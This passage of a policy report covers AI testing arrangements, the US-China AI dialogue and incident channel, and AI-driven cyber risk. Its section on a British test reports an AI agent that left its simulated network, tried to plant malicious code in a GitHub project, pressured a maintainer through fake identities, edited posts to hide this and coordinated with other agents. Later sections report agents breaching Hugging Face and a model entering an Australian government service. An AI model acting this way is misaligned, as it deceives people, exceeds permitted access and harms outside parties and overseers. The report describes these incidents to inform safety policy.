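Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places them before a broader release. Two law firms, Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Pillsbury, say they come before release to "trusted partners", which the government helps the developer choose. If the law firms are right, the government could have a model for well over 30 days before the public does.

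The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But later in June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Similar export controls could cut off a foreign institute in the middle of a test.

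Little is public about what allies do under the framework, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Allies have made their own arrangements with companies. The day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model (PPC Land, 2026). The Commission could not have used its enforcement powers under the AI Act for another two months. Britain's institute tests American models with their cyber filters switched off. Several governments may therefore be examining the same model separately, with no public rule on what they tell each other. Other countries may also learn less than before from published American results, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its evaluation reports while the order took effect.

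### A British test that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents in a government test acted against real people and organisations on the internet, the kind of incident that such tests should help prevent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which compared seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated computer networks. Agents went outside the simulation and acted against real targets in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long series by a single Mythos agent.

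That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, an American platform. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using fake identities it had created. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

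AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape. This was common practice among evaluators, so other institutes may have run the same risk. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it from unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

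AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction. Instructions can also be wrong. In four incidents Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

This is an international problem because it involves a British laboratory, an American model and a project whose users could be anywhere. Each country's institute is exposed to the others' mistakes. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Other institutes could adopt the same rules as a condition of joint testing. They would also need a rule for warning another country quickly when an agent reaches systems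 there. The network's guidance, completed the same month as the incident, leaves the design of secure test environments to other documents.

### Recognise each other's tests, or build one laboratory?

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own institute and accepts the others' results without repeating the work. OECD countries have used a version of this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using agreed methods and quality controls, the other members accept its data, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Japan could accept a British measurement of a model's hacking ability and set a stricter limit than Britain does.

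If one institute tested a model and the others accepted its results, developers would not have to give ten institutes access to an unreleased model, and secret material could stay with one trusted government. But the institutes first need methods that give similar results, and they do not yet have them for testing agents. A government may also be lenient with a company it wants to succeed. A system that included China would need a Chinese institute whose results others could trust. The planned US-China exchange on testing methods might eventually help create one.

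A common test body would use the same tools and graders for every model, and no government would evaluate its own companies' models. It could also help countries that contribute to joint tests but cannot run them. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and that neither Kenya nor Canada had a documented role in running one. For example, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. A common body would change this only if such countries helped choose the tests and could use the equipment themselves.

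But a single laboratory would have nobody else to catch its mistakes. The pilot's scoring error was found because three institutes had tested the same model. A single laboratory would also hold unreleased models from competing companies, which would make it a valuable target for spies. And the US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to hand over their best models and secret tests to an international staff.

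Mutual recognition therefore looks more realistic for unreleased models, as long as a second institute repeats some of the tests and can see the full logs. A common laboratory could start with open-weight models, which it could download without permission from a developer or a government.

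## What have the United States and China agreed, and what is missing?

China takes no part in the joint tests run by the network of institutes, so it deals with the United States on frontier AI mostly through direct talks. The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. Their leaders have also endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the United States, over major military action. None of this limits what developers in either country may build. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would receive the warnings.

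### One failed round, then two years without talks

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Biden administration sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) adds that the Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift export controls. Better-matched delegations might also have failed, because the two sides had come to discuss different things.

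In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi declared the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the 2026 Beijing summit, credits the Geneva round for this statement. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, think each government already considered the restraint wise for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. That makes the promise easy to keep, but it probably changed little.

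The two sides held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic instead offered the model to defenders, eventually 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused. Beijing now had a reason to discuss American models. Washington had a reason for talks as well, because Chinese models might soon reach similar abilities, as Singer expected.

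Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He named no topics. Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

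### The two statements from Washington

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in New York on 20 September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). China was slower to confirm the line. When a New York Times reporter asked Guo about it on 24 September, with Xi already in Washington, he referred the reporter to the responsible department (Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026)).

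Confirmation came on 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit ended. The American text is in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets its wording beside that of China's State Council:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
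| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences are so alike that negotiators must have worked from a common draft. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls the technology AI. This difference is harmless as long as Washington uses the new term for all AI. If a later administration went back to the usual meaning, an "SI incident" would have to involve a machine far beyond human ability, and the American text would cover almost nothing that has happened so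 far.

The governments differ more over the agreement's purpose. China's account of the leaders' talks adds that AI should be "always under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the arrangement looked more like the narrow American approach than the Chinese one. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026).

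The leaders also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, and the statements published the next day contain only a promise to set up a channel.

### Shenzhen and the November round

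On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither topic.

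Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC News that they both saw some guardrails as positive, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Euronews published an article the same day headlined *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

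Bessent made the firmest claim the next day, but he worded it in two ways. He first said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first wording would cover a system that picks individual targets, while the second covers only the launch of major operations. Neither wording specifies how much a human has to do to count as "involved". Both also come from one American official, so they are weaker evidence than the September texts, which both governments published.

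A near miss from the spring of 2026 suggests how little such a rule might prevent. Huxiu retells a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up. The Pentagon declined to comment. On this account people were involved throughout, so a mistaken raid on a Chinese ship would have complied with either of Bessent's versions. (Huxiu also suggests that the affair led to the incident channel, since the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. The dates are its only evidence, and Bessent had been promising an AI protocol since May.)

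It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and incident communication, but EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date by 17 November, the day before the summit opened. A week later, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary (2026) still described the round as set for that month. The White House could count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange", but Trump's remark about definitions suggests they did not settle how the channel would work.

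Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly trade, namely tariff cuts and a truce that the two sides extended by two months beyond its original 10 November expiry. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, because China's Commerce Ministry says the New York session was held under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

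### What an incident channel needs

Washington and Beijing already have ways to reach each other in a crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of policy recommendations, finds them lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The officer who answers a defence telephone at three in the morning may not know what model weights are, and probably has no authority to call a laboratory. For an AI channel to do better, the governments would have to settle six things in advance:

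- Threshold. They need a rule for which events to report, such as any case in which an AI agent enters a computer in the other country without permission.
- Staff. Each side names an office that is open day and night, with someone who understands the technology and can reach people who take decisions.
- Deadline. "Within 24 hours" means little until both sides know whether the clock starts when the agent breaks in, when the company notices, or when the company tells its government.
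- Format. Fixed fields, in both languages, give the time, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped and whether anyone intended it.
- Authentication. A forged warning could cause a panic or hide a real attack, so the receiver needs codes or cryptographic keys exchanged beforehand.
- Next steps. The receiver might have to acknowledge the message within an hour, preserve its records, and put questions to the sender before responding in any other way.

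Public statements settle almost none of this, though officials may have agreed on more in private. Before the Washington summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. Huxiu says the main dispute is over who decides which incidents count, since China does not want Washington to define the threshold alone. Bessent led for the United States, and China had not clearly said who would lead its side. One reason may be that, according to Asia Society, neither government has a body that combines the ability to evaluate models, national security authority and diplomatic coordination.

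Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents call for a warning, or how the recipient should react. According to EconoTimes's summary of the article, LaRoche worries that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to fill this gap. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity staff and people from industry. The reviews matter because the first report of an incident is often wrong, and each government would want to know whether the other had lied or had not known the facts.

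### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The AI agents in OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face between May and July 2026 and also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to Global Issues. OpenAI disclosed the breach two months before the United States and China announced their channel.

OpenAI would have had to make the first call, to an American agency. Hugging Face could detect an intruder, but OpenAI was in a much better position to establish that the intruder was its own software. The governments have not named the agency that would take such a call. CAISI understands model testing, the Treasury negotiated the channel, and other departments deal with intrusions, so OpenAI could have lost hours finding the right one.

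That agency would then have had to decide whether the breach met the threshold. If only national security threats counted, it could easily have decided that it did not, because one American company's software had broken into another American company. The breach would have met a threshold based on unauthorised access to anyone else's systems. Beijing had an interest in knowing about it because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and would have wanted to check whether the agents had read their private files or altered their models.

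Timing would have been a problem under any rule. In the British test that led to attacks on outsiders, the institute's staff took three days to notice, and the Hugging Face breach stretched over months. Even under a duty to warn within a day of discovery, Beijing could still have learned of the breach weeks after it began. The first message would also have contained little detail, perhaps that agents from a test had entered an outside company, that OpenAI was stopping them, that nobody had intended it, and that the damage was unknown.

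If a Chinese company had found traces of the agents first, it would have seen more than a thousand of them working together from the systems of a company that shares its models with the US government. A state operation would have seemed a likelier explanation than a test gone wrong. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned, in remarks quoted by *China-US launch AI dialogue*, that others could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks. A warning from Washington might not have convinced Beijing, because a government covering up an operation would also say "our agents escaped". Washington could have made the warning more credible by including details that China could check, such as times, network addresses and affected accounts, but these could also have revealed how the defenders traced the agents.

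Bessent's public reaction would have helped somewhat, because a foreign government can do more with a warning that names someone responsible. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the breach, not "a group of agents", and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

Another incident shows why the threshold can't depend on who owns the first computer the agent enters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally and has many ways to ask what happened. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had to judge, perhaps within hours, whether the intrusion was an accident.

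Warnings from China would raise a different problem, because Chinese developers release nearly all their models with open weights. A criminal in a third country could run one without anyone in China knowing. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, so the governments would have to decide whether China or whoever detects such an incident should report it.

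### Lines that worked and lines that rang unanswered

The Washington-Moscow hotline is the usual model for an AI channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the governments opened a direct link. It carried text rather than speech so that each leader could write in his own language and translators could work from the exact words. Operators at both ends tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty by mistake, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. An AI channel would carry similar messages, to assure the other government that what it was about to see was not an attack on it.

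The hotline had been open for eight years when Washington and Moscow agreed on a threshold for notification in 1971, promising to tell each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This weakens LaRoche's point a little, because a channel can be useful before anyone has defined what it is for. But a possible nuclear explosion is easier to recognise than an AI incident, and officials in 1967 did not need a definition to know that aircraft near a war zone might alarm Moscow.

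The United States has had a worse experience with hotlines to China. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take their calls. The two countries opened a defence telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

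This is partly because Chinese officers generally need political approval before they speak to the other side. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. A new line for AI will have the same problem unless Beijing lets its duty staff answer first and consult afterwards.

How much this matters depends on the incident. Lawfare published a scenario in June 2024 in which China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act together, and a call that waits for approval would come too late. The Hugging Face breach unfolded over weeks, so even a slow channel would have helped.

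Godek and Elmgren model their approach on the maritime safety talks that the two militaries have held since 1998, because those talks had regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical value to both sides. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

### Comparing notes or negotiating limits

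MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test for and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". Export controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

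Singer takes a similar view and sees better chances than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has since run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer would let each side explain how it organises red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not let them share the prompts that extract sensitive data from a model, or specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

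Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but wants the governments to define red lines, for instance on AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

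Both camps have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of safety measure. A government gains from better tests whatever its rival does, so exchanging technical information is enough for that purpose. But neither government is likely to hold back a model that promises a military or commercial lead unless the other does too, which requires a negotiation and some way to check that both comply. With a purely technical exchange, both countries could have excellent tests but no agreement on what to do when a model fails one.

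Chinese experts are divided along similar lines. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow exchanges. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants agreed red lines and would extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. A more suspicious commentator quoted in Asia Times says the United States will not compromise on anything China truly cares about, such as access to technology. Keeping export controls off the agenda makes the talks easier to defend in Washington, but it also removes what critics like him see as the main reason to attend.

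The incident channel doesn't fit neatly into the modest approach, though MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. Such a promise would achieve little unless both sides kept it, and they would have to agree on what "urgent" means. But neither country has to give up a model or a chip to warn the other, so this would be a much smaller concession than the limits McGuire has in mind. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios. The two governments could start by simulating a breach like the one at Hugging Face, with one side sending an unannounced practice warning and timing the other's reply.

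## What would a shared regime for AI-driven cyber risk contain?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, helped bring the United States and China back to talks and made other governments worry about their own software. A shared regime for AI-driven cyber risk would help countries fix vulnerabilities together, warn each other of attacks and agree not to attack some targets. Most of its parts already exist in an older form, but their designers assumed that finding a serious flaw takes a skilled person weeks or months.

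### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers have fixed both. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so the British government's tests are better evidence.

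The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way into the network.

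Sceptics argued that the alarm was overdone because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and its launch led to no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence. Test scores support the comparison. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos at 68.6%, though the institute's own April post gave Mythos 73%. The comparison offers some reassurance about the danger. It also means that controlling access to one company's model gains only a little time, because GPT-5.5 came out within weeks.

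### Who got access

Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) described it as invitation-only access for a small group of US firms. Britain's institute and US agencies also had the model.

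A bank in Madrid or Nairobi ran the same operating systems as the American partners and now knew that those systems contained thousands of serious flaws, but it could not look for the flaws itself. It would still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers issued a patch, but nobody was scanning the bank's own programs or those of its local suppliers.

Financial regulators were among the first to ask for more information. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, began collecting its members' information on Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A month later, Reuters (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would brief the board at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. On 2 June,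 Anthropic extended access to organisations in more countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The day after that expansion, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) set out two choices for middle powers. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Or they could negotiate as a bloc, use the existing network of testing institutes to respond to crises, and use AI companies' desire for foreign customers' trust as leverage. Chatham House preferred the second option, partly because alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis.

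### The order of 12 June

Nine days later, Anthropic received the export control order that made it withdraw its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered even foreign nationals on the company's own staff, so Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the department lifted the controls on both models four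 days later, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The order probably did only modest practical harm to foreign defenders, because it did not cover Anthropic's other models, which by the order's wording included Mythos Preview. But it came without notice, and the US government decided who would get Mythos 5 back first. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on an American model for its defences has to be prepared to lose it at any time.

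### Why shared software worries central banks

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack, because AI helps attackers find and exploit a flaw in shared software or cloud services before most banks have patched it.

Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, one bank a year has an outage on average, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is below one in a million. If the only cause is a flaw in a program that all 100 use, the average is still one bank a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 have an outage together. Each bank's risk is unchanged, so a supervisor who examines banks one at a time would miss the difference.

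Aldasoro and colleagues add that attackers may gain more than defenders from the same tools, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 machines, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an exploitable flaw, an attacker who can probe 100 of them has about a 10% chance of finding a way in. If the company then uses AI to halve the risk on every machine, but the attacker uses it to probe all 1,000, that chance rises to 39%.

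The bulletin prices a full attack at $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50–$100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek. These figures cover only computing, and a weaker model might fail many times. The evidence on actual damage was mixed. The number of newly published critical vulnerabilities rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, and monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Both increases could mean that defenders were finding more flaws. At the end of August, The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* noted that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

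Bailey's 31 August letter to the G20 finance ministers told financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. According to a summary by the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), the letter also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority. The FSB can coordinate regulators and recommend standards for banks, but it has no authority over AI developers.

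Externalities are another reason to act jointly. Most of the benefit of finding a flaw in shared software goes to its other users, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect that companies left to themselves will do too little to find and disclose flaws.

### Defender access

Defender access means early or special access to a powerful model for those who must protect systems from attacks the model could enable. Microsoft has run a similar program for vulnerabilities since 2008, giving security companies around the world technical details shortly before it releases patches. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese company from the program for a leak. In 2025, after attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software around the time the patches came out, it stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code.

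In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its invitations with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. The company still chooses among applicants, and American export law still applies. A shared regime would need public criteria covering, for instance, national response teams, central banks, hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software. It would also need a promise that they will be notified before anyone cuts off their access.

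Export rules can exempt defensive security work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Security researchers complained that the new controls would restrict their ordinary work, and in 2017 members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The United States could write a comparable exemption for foreign defenders who use American models. Because this would give up some of its freedom to act as abruptly as it did in June, its allies would probably have to ask for the exemption.

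### Disclosure and the timing of patches

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately, and they publish the details once a fix is ready, often within 90 days. Computer emergency response teams pass such warnings between countries. The first team started in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet, and hundreds now belong to a global forum called FIRST.

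In 2015 a UN group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, which the General Assembly then endorsed. The norms say that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and should not attack each other's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams to attack anyone. The teams have mostly kept working across borders, but politics sometimes interrupts this work. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

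Reporting of software flaws has also become more national. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours, which can be long before a fix exists. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose engineer had found the Log4j flaw that affected software worldwide. The company had reported the flaw to the maintainers in the United States without promptly telling the ministry.

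AI also makes the volume of flaws a problem. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. A long deadline for patching a flaw gives other people with similar models time to find it too, but a short one leads to hasty patches. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) summarised an FSB warning that rushed or badly made patches may add to the problems.

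Software makers also have to coordinate when they release patches, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2008 the makers of software for the internet's address system met in secret to deal with a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found. They all released patches on the same day, and the technical details stayed out of public view for 13 more days. A regime could make coordinated releases like this one routine for software that many countries depend on.

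### Incident reports and exercises

Governments already have ways to ask each other for help after an attack. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties, requires each party to staff a contact point 24 hours a day. Police use it, but Russia and China have never joined. Both signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, along with about 70 other states, but the United States did not. That convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

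Both treaties deal mainly with intentional crimes. They would help investigators trace a gang that used AI to rob a bank, but would apply poorly to the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break in.

A UN directory that opened in May 2024 fits better. Each state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 have done so. The UN regularly sends test messages to see who answers, though a state that answers a test can still ignore a real question. States could still use the directory to warn countries outside the US-China channel about AI incidents.

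The reports would need a common form. The FSB published one for the financial sector in 2025, and Adrian and colleagues want countries to use consistent definitions and thresholds. An AI version would need extra fields, such as which model was involved, whether its developer knew, and whether a person was directing it.

Adrian and colleagues also want exercises that combine a technical failure with its financial consequences. One exercise might simulate a flaw in a shared program that stops payments in several countries, leading depositors to withdraw money and central banks to decide whether to lend. Response teams from Asia and the Pacific, including Chinese, Japanese and Taiwanese teams, have held a joint drill almost every year since the mid-2000s, despite the region's many disputes. But the United States usually practises with its allies, and Qiao and colleagues found few countries with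 stable arrangements for joint responses to AI emergencies.

### Promises to leave some targets alone

Under the 2015 norms, a state should also not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure where this would break its obligations under international law. States can dispute when that condition applies, and they have followed this norm less closely than the others. In December 2015, a few months after the text appeared, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. The United States later charged Russian military officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malicious code that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. It has since accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power and water networks to prepare for a conflict, which China denies. Iran has blamed Israel and the United States for attacks that disabled its petrol stations.

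A narrower promise did a little better. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer such thefts from China over the next year, although the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

The best next attempt may be a promise not to tamper with the records of banks and payment systems. Britain's official list of national risks includes an attack that overwrites financial data and takes years to repair, according to The Record. The loss of confidence could spread to the attacker's own banks, so the United States and China both have a selfish reason to keep such a promise. North Korea, which has stolen large sums from foreign banks, has much less reason to keep it, and criminals have none.

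### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026, researchers at a company called Calif used AI to help build working attacks.

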